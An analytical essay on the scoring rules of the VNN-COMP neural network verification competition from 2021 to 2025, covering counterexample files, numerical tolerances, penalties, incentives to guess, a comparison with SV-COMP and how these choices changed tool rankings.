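The records differ on which method was used. The notes that VNN-COMP published with the scoring program show it set to voting, with odd-one-out and "ignore all conflicts" as alternatives. Bak and colleagues report category scores that use odd-one-out. Two years later, Brix and colleagues describe the 2021 rule as a majority vote. Anyone reproducing the published scores therefore has to check the setting first.

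### The counterexample file of 2022

Bak and colleagues ended their account of 2021 by calling for a standard counterexample format, and the organisers introduced one the following year. Müller and colleagues describe it as similar to VNN-LIB. A tool that answered sat now had to supply a counterexample, and it lost 100 points if the counterexample was missing or invalid, the same penalty as for a false unsat. The organisers also dropped the special score for easy violations, so every correct answer was worth 10 points.

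The file was meant to give both the input and the output that the network returns for it. For the input (0.5, 0.6) to the small classifier, the contents could look like this, in an illustrative layout:

```
((X0 0.5)
 (X1 0.6)
 (Y0 0.0)
 (Y1 0.1))
```

The first two lines are enough, since anyone with the network can compute the other two, but the reported outputs help find errors. If they differ widely from those of the reference execution, the tool may have read the network file incorrectly or listed the inputs in the wrong order.

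A program can check such a file in five steps:

1. Read the values. If the file is missing or unreadable, there is nothing to check and the sat answer fails.
2. Test the input constraints. In the box of ±0.2, x₀ must lie between 0.5 and 0.9 and x₁ between 0.2 and 0.6.
3. Run the network on the reported input with ONNX Runtime.
4. Compare the outputs of this run with those in the file.
5. Test the output constraints, which in this example means checking that y₁ is at least as large as y₀.

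Rounding can affect both step 2, as with the earlier bounds of 0.1 and 0.55, and step 4. For this input, a tool that works in 64 bits reports y₁ as 0.1, while the 32-bit reference execution gets about 0.10000002. A comparison without a tolerance would treat the two values as different.

### Absolute and relative tolerances

Programs that compare numbers like these often combine two kinds of tolerance. An absolute tolerance a allows the same difference whatever the size of the numbers, while a relative tolerance r allows a difference in proportion to their size. A common test accepts two values if

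|reported − recomputed| ≤ a + r × |recomputed|.

With illustrative values of a = 10⁻⁶ and r = 10⁻⁵, an output of 0.1 may differ by 2 × 10⁻⁶, and an output of 5,000 by slightly more than 0.05. Large outputs need the relative part because neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near 5,000 are about 0.0005 apart. With the absolute tolerance alone, the test would reject even a difference in the last binary digit.

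This flexibility can cause an error in step 5, depending on which outputs the program tests. Suppose the reference execution gives class 0 a score of 5,000.02 and class 1 a score of 5,000.00. Class 0 has the higher score, so the input isn't a counterexample. A tool reports 5,000.00 and 5,000.01 instead. Each number is within 0.05 of the recomputed one, so the comparison in step 4 succeeds.

The program rejects the input if step 5 tests the recomputed outputs, but accepts it if step 5 tests the tool's own outputs, where class 1 appears to be ahead. In that case, the tolerance for comparing outputs also acts as a tolerance for the violation itself. For two scores of this size, it could hide a shortfall of about 0.1, since one score can be 0.05 too low and the other 0.05 too high.

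Müller and colleagues don't say which outputs the 2022 program tested, what absolute and relative tolerances it used, or what categories it sorted counterexamples into. They refer readers to the scoring scripts in the separate results repository. Without the settings in those scripts, we can't tell how much error the 2022 check allowed. The competition's website (VNN-COMP, 2022) linked to the repository and asked readers to help audit the results.

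The written rules distinguish only between valid counterexamples and everything else. However, a tool can report a correct input with the wrong output, for example because it rounded too coarsely when writing the file. The input still proves that the property is false, because the reference execution shows the violation, but a check that requires matching outputs would reject it.

### Fewer arguments, but still many wrong answers

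Müller and colleagues report that tools again contradicted each other, but that the new counterexample files often made it possible to establish the correct answer. They list 48 penalties on the scored benchmarks. CGDTest, a tool from the University of Waterloo and Borealis AI, received 41 of them, VeraPak received 5, and Marabou and α,β-CROWN received 1 each.

The total is close to the 58 mismatches of 2021, but it is much better evidence of faults in the tools. A mismatch in 2021 meant that more tools had given the opposite answer. In 2022 a tool lost points for answering unsat if another tool had produced an input that violated the property, however many tools had also answered unsat. CGDTest in particular often answered unsat on instances where other tools found counterexamples.

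In the invented instance with five tools, E would now submit (0.5, 0.6) as a counterexample, the organisers would run the network on it, and A to D would each lose 100 points. The result would be the same if four hundred tools disagreed with E. However, the rule works only if E saves the counterexample to a file.

### The counterexample that came too late

One of the 48 penalties went to a tool that had given the right answer. The penalty was for an instance of collins-rul-cnn, a benchmark from Collins Aerospace. Its three networks use sensor readings to estimate how much longer a part, such as a bearing or an aircraft engine, will last. The instance is the 20th property, according to a footnote to the benchmark's results.

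α,β-CROWN answered sat on this property and CGDTest answered unsat. The version of α,β-CROWN in the competition failed to save its counterexample to disk, so the organisers had no input to check. They counted the sat answer as incorrect and deducted 100 points.

After the scoring, the α,β-CROWN team supplied a counterexample that proved the answer was sat. The organisers acknowledged this in the footnote and marked the penalty with an asterisk, but didn't withdraw it. The team fixed the fault in a later version of the tool.

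CGDTest, which had given the wrong answer, apparently earned points for it. With no valid counterexample at the time of scoring, the rule made unsat the accepted answer. The results credit CGDTest with just one unsat answer on this benchmark, which must be the one on the 20th property if the organisers applied their rule as written. CGDTest also had 42 correct sat answers and 15 penalties there, for a total of −984 points. The numbers add up only if each of its 43 credited answers earned the full speed bonus:

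43 × 12 − 15 × 100 = −984

So the false unsat was worth 12 points, while the true sat cost 100.

The mistake had little effect on the overall result. α,β-CROWN had 612 points on the benchmark, or 84.2 percent of the best tool's 727. With credit for the sat answer instead of a penalty, it would have had at least 722, or about 99 percent. The mistake therefore lowered its overall score by roughly 15 points, and it still won the competition with 1,274.9 points to the second-place tool's 1,017.5. Penalizing CGDTest would not have changed the ranking, since its score on this benchmark was already negative and counted as 0.

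The 2021 methods might have handled this instance better. If α,β-CROWN and CGDTest were the only tools that answered, as the footnote suggests but doesn't state, both voting and odd-one-out would have ignored the instance. α,β-CROWN would not have earned its 10 points but would have kept the other 100. But if more tools had answered unsat, the old methods would also have penalised α,β-CROWN, and no counterexample could have prevented the penalty.

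There is a case for leaving the score as it was. Saving the counterexample was part of the task, and every team could test its tool on the organisers' system before the deadline. If late evidence counted, a team could keep searching for weeks after the results came out, with no time limit and on any hardware. The competition measures what a tool finds within the time limit, and a counterexample supplied afterwards doesn't by itself show that the tool found it in time.

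That argument justifies withholding the 10 points better than it justifies deducting 100. A user of the tool would care much more about a false claim than a missing file, but the rule treats them alike because the organisers can't tell them apart when scoring. If a missing file carried no penalty, a tool could guess sat and omit the counterexample.

Awarding points for the false unsat answer is harder to defend. The rule treated the lack of a submitted counterexample as a reason to accept unsat, even though a counterexample might still exist. The organisers could have rejected the sat answer and left the unsat answer unscored too, as they did with tied votes in 2021. But then any tool could have cancelled a rival's correct unsat answer by claiming sat without evidence, though it would have been penalised itself.

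The same weakness affects instances where no tool answers sat. CGDTest searches for violating inputs by gradient descent, which changes an input step by step to bring it closer to a violation. Its description in the 2022 results mentions no method for proving that no such input exists. On the benchmark of large image classifiers, it still received credit for 95 unsat answers, 26 more than α,β-CROWN, and lost points on only 3. For at least one of the 95, no other tool gave any answer, so the official unsat result is based only on CGDTest's answer.

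## 2023 and 2024: recomputed outputs and a penalty of 150 points

The counterexample file introduced in 2022 was meant to contain both an input and the network's output for it. In 2023, when seven teams took part, some files had no output and others had one that differed from what ONNX Runtime computed for the same input. The rules didn't clearly cover either case, so the organisers had to decide what to do.

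In 2023, the scoring program discarded every output that a tool had reported. It took only the input from each counterexample file, ran the network on it and tested the specification on the recomputed output. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes the same procedure for the 2024 edition in almost the same words.

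Suppose three tools report the input (0.5, 0.6) for the small classifier with the box of ±0.2. The first tool's file gives the correct scores, 0 and 0.1, the second gives no scores, and the third gives 0 and 0.3. The organisers' rule accepts all three because the reference execution returns 0 and 0.1 each time, and class 1 therefore wins.

The rule also closes the loophole in the earlier example with two scores near 5,000, because the verdict doesn't depend on the outputs a tool reports. Even accurately reported outputs don't count, so a tool whose GPU gives a slightly different margin still needs an output tolerance.

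### Should a wrong output cost anything?

The best reason to ignore the reported outputs is that the input alone proves the violation. A rule that penalised differences between reported and recomputed outputs would also need its own tolerance for rounding. Since the rules hadn't announced a penalty for a missing output, a 150-point deduction would have been a harsh way to settle the ambiguity.

On the other hand, the format did call for the outputs, and some teams had supplied them correctly. If the tool that reports 0.3 instead of 0.1 has misread the network file, its unsat answers are also about the wrong network, and the organisers cannot check those answers directly.

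That is a good reason to publish the mismatches but a weak reason to mark a true sat answer as incorrect, so the organisers' scoring choice seems right.

The organisers also published an alternative ranking for 2023, in which a missing or incorrect output leads to a penalty. The official ranking gives 10 points for a valid input with a bad output, while the alternative deducts 150, a difference of 160 points. If a tool has n correct answers on a benchmark and k of them come with bad outputs, its total under the alternative is

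10(n − k) − 150k = 10n − 160k.

The total reaches zero when k is one sixteenth of n. Ten bad outputs would wipe out all the points a tool earned on the benchmark from 160 correct answers. Unsat answers come without an output, so the alternative ranking is harsher on tools that find many counterexamples than on tools that mostly prove properties.

### From points to a final score

Each correct answer, sat or unsat, earns 10 points. A timeout, a crash or an "unknown" earns 0, and an incorrect answer loses 150, up from 100 in 2022. The organisers also dropped the speed bonuses. They still measure how long each tool takes to start, but only to adjust its time limits.

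As in 2021, a tool's score on each benchmark was its points as a percentage of the best tool's points, and its final score was the sum of its benchmark scores. On the 2024 benchmark cifar100, which uses image classifiers, α,β-CROWN solved 149 of the 200 instances and earned 1,490 points. This was the highest total, so it scored 100 despite leaving 51 instances unsolved. PyRAT, a tool from the French research institute CEA List, earned 920 points and scored 61.7.

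An error still lowers a tool's score more on a small benchmark than on a large one. In 2024 nnenum, a tool from Stony Brook University, made one error on linearizenn, which had 60 instances, and one on safenlp, which had 1,080. On linearizenn, where the best tool had 600 points, the 150-point penalty lowered nnenum's score by 25. On safenlp, where the best tool had 10,800, it lowered the score by 1.4.

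In 2023 NNV received 41 penalties on the YOLO benchmark, which uses an object-detection network, and ended up with

41 × (−150) = −6,150 points.

It had no correct answers there to offset any of the penalties. The organisers reported the result as 0 percent, so the 2021 rule for negative totals apparently still applied:

benchmark score = 100 × max(points, 0) / best tool's points.

Without this floor at zero, a single bad benchmark could decide a tool's final place. When the YOLO benchmark ran again in 2024, the best tool earned 600 points. Relative to that total, −6,150 points would give a score of −1,025, enough to cancel out perfect scores on all ten benchmarks that counted in 2023.

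The 2024 results confirm that negative totals count as zero. Marabou had −53,550 points on safenlp, and its final score of 751.0 matches the sum of its other eleven benchmark scores, apart from a small rounding difference. If the organisers had counted negative totals, safenlp would have contributed about −496 to Marabou's final score, dropping it from third place to sixth.

But the floor also means that a tool whose total is already negative loses nothing by making more errors. Marabou's correct answers on safenlp were worth 6,750 points, which the first 45 penalties cancelled. It received 402 penalties there, so the other 357 did not affect its score.

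### When a doubtful answer pays

Let q be the chance that an answer is wrong and the organisers find out. The tool gets 10 points with probability 1 − q and loses 150 with probability q, so it can expect

10(1 − q) − 150q = 10 − 160q

points. This is positive when q is below 1/16, or 6.25 percent. With the old penalty of 100, and leaving speed bonuses aside, the limit was 1/11, or about 9.1 percent. The higher penalty therefore matters for answers with a risk between those two values, which used to be worth giving but no longer are.

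For a sat answer, q is the chance that the counterexample fails the check, since the organisers test every file. An unsat answer is penalised only if it is wrong and another tool finds a valid counterexample. If w is the chance that the answer is wrong and d is the chance that another tool then finds a counterexample, q equals w × d. If d is 1/4, an unsat answer has a positive expected value as long as w is below 1/4. If d is less than 1/16, even an answer that is certainly wrong has a positive expected value.

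A false unsat is therefore the safer error to risk, even though the rules set the same penalty for both kinds. To keep the limit for w at 1/16, the penalty for a false unsat would have to be 310 points if other tools exposed half of these errors, and 630 if they exposed a quarter. The organisers can't work out the required penalty exactly, because they don't know how many false unsat answers go unexposed.

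The floor makes guessing even more attractive. Suppose a tool can't solve any of a benchmark's 20 instances but answers unsat on all of them, and each answer has an independent 10 percent chance of being exposed as wrong. That chance is above the limit of 6.25 percent, so without a floor the tool could expect to lose 120 points. With the floor, it scores 200 if no errors are exposed, 40 if one is, and 0 otherwise, for an expected total of about +35 points.

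### The comparison with SV-COMP

SV-COMP, the Competition on Software Verification, is a similar contest for tools that check C or Java programs. In *Improvements in Software Verification and Witness Validation*, Beyer and Strejček describe the 2025 edition, which used the same point values as in 2021. A tool earns 2 points for correctly proving that a program satisfies its property and loses 32 for a wrong proof. It earns 1 point for correctly reporting a violation and loses 16 for a false alarm.

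| Competition and answer | Correct | Incorrect | Answering pays if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| VNN-COMP 2022, either answer (no speed bonus) | +10 | −100 | 1/11 |
| VNN-COMP 2023 and 2024, either answer | +10 | −150 | 1/16 |
| SV-COMP, proof | +2 | −32 | 1/17 |
| SV-COMP, violation | +1 | −16 | 1/17 |

SV-COMP deducts twice as many points for a wrong proof as for a false alarm, but it also awards twice as many for a correct proof as for a correctly reported violation. Either answer therefore raises a tool's expected score only if its chance of being wrong is below 1/17. If a tool gives both kinds of answer, one wrong proof cancels 32 correctly reported violations, whereas in VNN-COMP any error cancels 15 correct answers of either kind.

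There is a good argument for penalizing a false proof more heavily than a false counterexample. Engineers can dismiss a false counterexample by running the network once, but a false proof may persuade them to stop looking for faults. VNN-COMP penalizes both equally, and its weaker checks on unsat answers make the problem worse.

SV-COMP can also detect wrong proofs more reliably, because each task comes with an expected result. A tool that wrongly reports a proof loses 32 points even if no other tool finds the violation. VNN-COMP has no expected results for most of its instances.

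The expected results also let SV-COMP distinguish a false answer from one without sufficient evidence. Tools normally have to support their answers with a file called a witness, which separate programs called validators try to confirm. Some categories don't require witnesses for proofs. If an answer matches the expected result but no validator confirms a required witness, Beyer and Strejček call it "correct-unconfirmed", and it scores zero points. Under that rule, α,β-CROWN would not have lost 100 points in 2022 for a true sat answer whose counterexample it failed to save.

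VNN-COMP could apply the same rule on some instances without knowing the answers in advance. Once one tool supplies a valid counterexample, every other sat answer on that instance must be correct. The organisers could then give 0 points to a tool that answered sat but whose counterexample file is missing or unreadable, and keep the penalty for tools that answered unsat.

SV-COMP and VNN-COMP also combine their results differently. Beyer (2023) lists among SV-COMP's principles that a ranking measure should be "computable in isolation for one tool". SV-COMP divides a tool's points in each category by the number of tasks, adds up the results and multiplies the sum by the average number of tasks per category. VNN-COMP divides a tool's points on each benchmark by the best tool's points, so a tool's score can fall because another tool solved more instances. If the best total on a benchmark rises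 from 1,000 to 1,250, the score of a tool with 800 points drops from 80 to 64, even if its answers stay the same.

### Incorrect results in 2024

The 2024 edition had eight teams and, for the first time, two scored tracks. A benchmark entered the regular track if at least half of the participants voted for it, and the remaining benchmarks formed an extended track. The burden of proof and the point values stayed the same, and reported outputs were still discarded.

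In the regular track, the organisers counted 787 results as incorrect, compared with 48 on the scored benchmarks of 2022.

| Tool | Incorrect results | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou | 403 | 402 on safenlp, 1 on ACAS Xu |
| NeuralSAT | 281 | all eight benchmarks with recorded answers |
| CORA | 101 | 54 on cora, 36 on ACAS Xu, 11 on collins-rul-cnn |
| nnenum | 2 | 1 on linearizenn, 1 on safenlp |

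The other four tools, including α,β-CROWN, had none. NeuralSAT and CORA received penalties for correct answers in the wrong format, so the increase since 2022 doesn't mean that verifiers had become less reliable. A higher penalty couldn't have prevented these errors, because the teams didn't know about the problem when they submitted their tools.

Marabou's penalties on safenlp are harder to explain. The benchmark contains 1,080 instances with two small text classifiers. In each instance, the verifier must determine whether every point in a box around the numerical representations of a sentence and its variations gets the same label. α,β-CROWN received credit on every instance, with 421 unsat answers and 659 sat answers. Marabou received credit for 300 unsat and 375 sat answers, but not on the remaining 121 instances where the accepted answer was unsat and 284 where it was sat.

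Marabou's 402 penalties must all be on these 405 instances. At least 118 were therefore on instances where the accepted answer was unsat, so Marabou must have answered sat without a valid counterexample. At least 281 were on instances where the accepted answer was sat, and Marabou either answered unsat or answered sat with a counterexample that failed the check. Brix and colleagues don't give the cause, and the totals aren't enough to tell whether it was rounding, the file format or a fault in the tool.

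### How a format error changed second place

NeuralSAT, developed at George Mason University, received credit for 489 unsat answers in the regular track but not for a single sat answer. All 281 of its penalties came from the way it reported sat results. On the metaroom benchmark, it had 91 correct unsat answers and seven penalties:

91 × 10 − 7 × 150 = −140.

It had solved 91 percent of the instances but scored 0. The same happened on its other seven benchmarks, so it finished last with 0 points.

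On one ACAS Xu instance, NeuralSAT lost 150 points because the scoring program treated its badly formatted answer as a wrong one. Five other tools received credit for answering sat, and the organisers already knew from those tools' valid counterexamples that the property was false.

Brix and colleagues kept the original ranking in the main results and added a second one in an appendix, after fixing the format problems.

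| Tool | Original score (place) | Score after the fixes (place) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1200.0 (1) | 1200.0 (1) |
| NeuralSAT | 0 (8) | 1113.1 (2) |
| PyRAT | 1000.8 (2) | 1000.8 (3) |
| Marabou | 751.0 (3) | 751.0 (4) |
| nnenum | 572.5 (4) | 572.5 (5) |
| NNV | 530.0 (5) | 530.0 (6) |
| CORA | 251.7 (7) | 439.5 (7) |
| NeVer2 | 262.3 (6) | 262.3 (8) |

The change in format doesn't seem to account for all of NeuralSAT's improvement. The original results list it on only eight regular benchmarks, which can give at most 800 points. If all 281 penalties became correct answers, its score would be about 725, just behind Marabou in fourth place. The remaining 388 points must come mostly from the four benchmarks where it originally had no recorded answers. Perhaps the format problem had also kept those answers out of the results, or the organisers ran a newer version of the tool. The appendix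 is titled "Results After Tool Updates", but Brix and colleagues don't explain the difference.

In the extended track, the format does explain the whole change in NeuralSAT's score. NeuralSAT had 11 penalties on a traffic-sign benchmark, where the best tool had 450 points. Counting those 11 answers as correct adds 24.4 to its original score of 46.4, which matches the published new score of 70.9, allowing for rounding.

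Both teams missed the problem because the test system showed the expected sat and unsat answers when they submitted their tools, and the organisers only ran the scoring program later. For future editions, Brix and colleagues planned to describe the format in more detail and run the scoring program at submission time. They also proposed giving a result 0 points instead of a penalty if the program couldn't read it, but wanted to discuss this with the participants first.

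The proposal wouldn't reward guessing, since a sat answer with an unreadable file would earn no more than "unknown". It could hide some real errors, because a tool with a false counterexample would escape the penalty if its file was also unreadable. That seems a smaller problem than ranking a tool last for correct answers.

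## 2025: one set of runs scored under two tolerances

Seven tools completed the 2025 edition, and the organisers presented the results in Zagreb that July, according to VNN-COMP's website. The point values hadn't changed since 2023, and the organisers still took only the input from each counterexample file. While preparing the report, they found inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another.

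Wu (2025) told the teams about these cases on 19 November in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*. The organisers had decided to publish two sets of results, one with no tolerance and one with a small tolerance.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, published in December by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), defines the two criteria. With zero tolerance, a counterexample is valid if the organisers' own run of the network violates the specification. With the small tolerance, that run may miss the violation by up to 10⁻⁶. The invented input from earlier, on which a GPU and a processor gave different results, would be valid only with the small tolerance.

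Kaulen and colleagues say they hadn't discovered this problem in previous competitions. But Ladner and colleagues wrote a year later that previous editions had allowed violations "within a fixed tolerance". If so, the tolerance may have hidden the problem, because a borderline counterexample would have passed without anyone noticing it was borderline.

### The two rankings

The regular track had 16 benchmarks, so a perfect score was 1,600.

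| Tool | Zero tolerance (place) | Tolerance 10⁻⁶ (place) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1566.9 (1) | 1600.0 (1) | +33.1 |
| NeuralSAT | 1430.2 (2) | 1360.1 (2) | −70.1 |
| PyRAT | 1228.4 (3) | 1218.5 (3) | −9.9 |
| CORA | 987.2 (4) | 954.6 (4) | −32.6 |
| NNV | 796.4 (5) | 697.3 (6) | −99.1 |
| nnenum | 740.3 (6) | 740.8 (5) | +0.5 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 (7) | 529.0 (7) | −64.3 |

Only NNV and nnenum swap places between the two rankings. On the nine benchmarks of the extended track, every tool has the same results under both criteria. Kaulen and colleagues use the zero-tolerance ranking for the places in their list of participants and call the other ranking an alternative.

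The organisers chose the tolerance after seeing the results, and NNV and nnenum come from the research groups of the competition's two general chairs. Publishing only one ranking would have favoured one chair's tool over the other's, so publishing both was sensible.

### Why a looser check finds more errors

A looser check can produce fewer incorrect sat answers, because more counterexamples pass. But each instance has only one accepted answer, so a counterexample that passes also makes every unsat answer on that instance wrong.

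Suppose tool A reports a borderline counterexample and tool B answers unsat. With zero tolerance, A's counterexample can't prove B wrong, so B earns 10 points. With the small tolerance it can, so B loses 150 points, and its total is 160 points lower for the same answer.

The published counts follow this pattern:

| Tool | Credited unsat answers, zero tolerance | Credited unsat answers, 10⁻⁶ | Incorrect results, zero tolerance | Incorrect results, 10⁻⁶ | Answers changed |
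|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 1,122 | 740 | 55 | 437 | 382 |
| NNV | 747 | 728 | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| CORA | 926 | 908 | 2 | 20 | 18 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,382 | 1,370 | 5 | 17 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 1,074 | 1,072 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1,493 | 1,493 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 810 | 810 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 62 | 495 | 433 |

For every tool, the number of incorrect results rises by exactly as much as the number of credited unsat answers falls. All 433 changes are therefore unsat answers that the organisers accepted with zero tolerance and penalised with the small one. Each tool gives one answer per instance, so SobolBox's 382 changes alone come from 382 different instances.

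The other 62 incorrect results don't depend on the tolerance. SobolBox received 55 of them, including 33 on sat-relu, a benchmark that encodes logic puzzles as networks.

### Four benchmarks account for every change

The results for each benchmark show where the answers changed:

- **safenlp** (text classifiers): 382 answers from SobolBox
- **cifar100** (image classifiers): 19 answers from NNV
- **soundnessbench** (networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples): 18 answers from CORA and 12 from NeuralSAT
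- **metaroom** (indoor images under tiny camera movements): 2 answers from PyRAT

CORA and NeuralSAT may have given some of their changed answers on the same instances, so between 421 and 433 instances have a changed verdict. That is about 16 percent of the 2,699 in the regular track.

Apart from small rounding differences, the changes in the scores come from the same four benchmarks. A dash means the tool has no results on the benchmark.

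| Tool | cifar100 | metaroom | safenlp | soundnessbench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | +32.1 | +1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | +12.9 | +1.0 | 0 | −84.0 |
| PyRAT | +21.4 | −31.3 | 0 | – |
| CORA | +2.5 | +1.0 | 0 | −36.0 |
| NNV | −100.0 | +1.0 | 0 | – |
| nnenum | – | +0.5 | 0 | – |
| SobolBox | – | – | −64.4 | – |

NNV lost its place on cifar100. With zero tolerance it had 190 credited unsat answers there and 1,900 points, the highest total. With the small tolerance, 19 of those answers became wrong:

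171 × 10 − 19 × 150 = −1,140.

A negative total counts as 0, so NNV's benchmark score fell from 100 to 0. α,β-CROWN then had the highest total, 1,290 points, so its score rose from 67.9 to 100 without any change in its answers. The other tools' scores on cifar100 rose by the same factor, about 1.47.

NNV would have stayed ahead of nnenum, which scored 740.8, with up to eight changed answers. Eight would have left it with about 745 points, and nine with about 733. The penalties lowered NNV's score much more than the lost credit did. If the organisers had given 0 points for each of the 19 disputed answers instead of deducting 150, NNV would have had 1,710 points on cifar100, still the highest total, and would have kept fifth place.

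PyRAT lost 31.3 points on metaroom because of two answers, but NNV's fall on cifar100 offset about two thirds of that loss. By contrast, most of SobolBox's 382 changed answers on safenlp did not affect its score, because 44 were enough to remove all 6,950 of its points there.

### The sat answers that didn't change

Every tool has the same number of credited sat answers under both criteria: 1,082 for α,β-CROWN, 1,055 for NeuralSAT, 1,018 for PyRAT, 946 for CORA, 786 for nnenum, 354 for NNV and 317 for SobolBox. These counts don't fit the zero-tolerance rule as the report states it. The strict check should reject any counterexample that passes only within the tolerance, and the tool that reported it should lose a credited sat answer and gain a penalty.

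In the zero-tolerance results for metaroom, PyRAT gets credit for 97 unsat answers and α,β-CROWN for 5 sat answers. That makes 102 answers on a benchmark with only 100 instances, so on at least two instances the organisers gave PyRAT 10 points for unsat and α,β-CROWN 10 points for sat.

The same count works on the other three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN's sat answers | Other tool's unsat answers | Instances with both credited | Changed answers |
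|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| metaroom | 100 | 5 | 97 (PyRAT) | at least 2 | 2 |
| cifar100 | 200 | 29 | 190 (NNV) | at least 19 | 19 |
| soundnessbench | 50 | 50 | 18 (CORA) | 18 | 18 |
| soundnessbench | 50 | 50 | 12 (NeuralSAT) | 12 | 12 |
| safenlp | 1,080 | 647 | 795 (SobolBox) | at least 362 | 382 |

The true number for safenlp must be at least 382. α,β-CROWN answered all 1,080 instances and received no penalty under either criterion, so it must have answered sat on every instance where the small tolerance made SobolBox's unsat answer wrong.

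The burden-of-proof rule should make these double credits impossible. Most likely, under the zero-tolerance scoring, a tool that reported a borderline counterexample kept its 10 points, but the counterexample didn't count against tools that answered unsat. The two rankings would then differ only in whether a borderline counterexample can prove another tool wrong.

Ladner and colleagues describe something very similar, saying that under the earlier rules two contradictory answers "could in principle both be considered correct". The 2026 rules make a separate class for borderline counterexamples official. But Kaulen and colleagues don't mention the identical sat counts or describe such a class, so the explanation is still an inference from the tables.

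A check that really had zero tolerance would have changed the results far more. On safenlp, α,β-CROWN would have kept its 433 unsat answers and 265 of its 647 sat answers, and received 382 penalties:

698 × 10 − 382 × 150 = −50,320.

The winner would also have had negative totals on cifar100 and soundnessbench, so it would have scored 0 on three of the 16 benchmarks. Other tools would have lost points too, since many of them found counterexamples on the same instances. Neither published ranking shows the results under the strict rule as written.

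### More borderline cases than rounding should produce

Kaulen and colleagues attribute the problem to floating-point rounding. Rounding can explain a few disputed inputs, but it is a weak explanation for 382 safenlp instances.

SobolBox keeps its credit on one of these instances only if no other tool supplied a strictly valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, NeuralSAT, CORA and nnenum each had credit for between 636 and 647 sat answers on the benchmark. Allowing for the few they missed, all five must have reported a counterexample on at least 366 of the 382 instances, and all of those counterexamples must have failed the strict check.

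If each of the five borderline counterexamples had an even chance of failing on the organisers' machine, independently of the others, all five would fail on about one instance in 32. The tools also search in different ways, so it would be odd if they kept stopping within a millionth of the boundary. The safenlp networks have a single hidden layer of 128 neurons, so rounding errors have little chance to build up.

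Input rounding could explain the pattern better. Ladner and colleagues say that the earlier tolerance could apply to the feasible region, the set of allowed inputs, so the 10⁻⁶ in the 2025 report may have covered the input bounds as well as the outputs. Storing an input in 32 bits could put it about a billionth out of bounds, as with the bound of 0.1 earlier. An exact check would then reject the counterexample, however large its margin was.

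A safenlp instance has 30 inputs. If a tool puts all of them on a bound, and each has an even chance of rounding outwards, the chance that none ends up outside is 1 in 2³⁰, or about one in a billion. With only five inputs on a bound, it is 1 in 32. Solvers and attacks both tend to end up at the bounds, so all five tools could easily fail the same check on hundreds of instances this way.

This is a guess, because Kaulen and colleagues say only that the tolerance applies "when checking the violation of the specification", and the cases they describe involve outputs. If it is right, most of the 382 disputed verdicts have little to do with hardware, because the networks do violate their properties and the tools could have avoided the dispute by rounding their inputs inwards.

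### The case for each criterion

One advantage of zero tolerance is that it checks the specification as its author wrote it. Even a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ can cause a correct unsat answer to be scored as wrong. This would happen for the small classifier with a box of ±0.1499997, where class 0 always leads, but by as little as 6 × 10⁻⁷. With zero tolerance, the organisers also wouldn't have to justify a particular value. They give no reason for choosing 10⁻⁶ over 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁷.

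One argument for the small tolerance is that a verdict shouldn't depend on which machine the organisers use. Another is that false unsat answers go unpunished if borderline counterexamples don't count as proof.

The second problem was much bigger in 2025. All 50 instances of soundnessbench are sat by design, so all 30 changed answers there were wrong. The zero-tolerance ranking gave CORA 180 points and NeuralSAT 120 for those wrong answers.

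NNV's 19 changed answers were almost certainly wrong too. According to cifar100's designers, around 18 percent of its instances, or about 36 of 200, have known counterexamples. NNV answered unsat on 190, so about 26 of those answers should be wrong. On safenlp, SobolBox based its unsat answers on sampling, which can miss violations. At least four other tools reported a counterexample on nearly every disputed instance.

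PyRAT's two answers on metaroom are the exception. Its developers say its bounds remain correct under floating-point rounding. PyRAT ran without a GPU, while the three tools that found counterexamples on both instances (α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA) ran with one. The correct answer may really depend on the hardware in these cases, or PyRAT may have a bug, and the published results aren't enough to tell which.

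The small tolerance probably corrected 431 wrong verdicts and may have penalised two correct proofs, which makes it the better criterion for the 2025 results. But the comparison depends on which tools entered. If every tool in an edition computed its bounds carefully, there would be few false unsat answers to catch, and the risk of penalising a correct proof would matter more.

Counting the changed answers also misses some borderline cases. A borderline counterexample changes a verdict only if some other tool answered unsat on the same instance. If every tool answered sat or gave no answer, the results look the same under both criteria, even if no counterexample would pass a strict check.

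### Counterexamples that hold on every machine

Kaulen and colleagues suggest these disputes might motivate research into counterexamples that are robust across different hardware. They don't propose a method, though some are fairly obvious.

A tool could keep searching after it finds its first violation. In the small classifier with the box of ±0.2, a search might first reach the input (0.5499999, 0.5500001), where class 1 leads by only 2 × 10⁻⁷, and another machine could reverse that result. If the search continues towards the corner (0.5, 0.6), the lead grows to 0.1, which is far too large for ordinary rounding to reverse. Since the competition no longer awards speed bonuses, the extra search doesn't lower the tool's score as long as it finishes within the time limit.

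With even less effort, a tool could run the input through ONNX Runtime on a CPU before reporting it, and continue searching if the violation disappears. This wouldn't guarantee the same result on the organisers' machine, but it would catch many of the differences between the tool's own GPU code and the reference execution.

For a stronger guarantee, a tool could calculate how far rounding might move the margin at that one input. When a computer adds n numbers in 32-bit arithmetic, the error is at most roughly

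n × 6 × 10⁻⁸ × (the sum of their absolute values),

whatever order it adds them in. For 1,000 numbers whose absolute values sum to 10, that is 6 × 10⁻⁴. The tool would have to carry such bounds through every layer, and they would usually be much larger than the real error. They also wouldn't cover shortcuts such as TF32, which round more coarsely. But the calculation concerns a single input, so it would be far easier than proving a property for a whole region.

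Some instances have no robust counterexample. In a box of ±r around the image (0.7, 0.4), the largest lead for class 1 is 2r − 0.3. With r = 0.1500001, this largest lead is 2 × 10⁻⁷, so the correct answer is sat, but every counterexample is borderline. If the competition accepted only robust counterexamples, it would have to leave such an instance unscored. Otherwise it would reward a false unsat answer, as the zero-tolerance ranking did in 2025.

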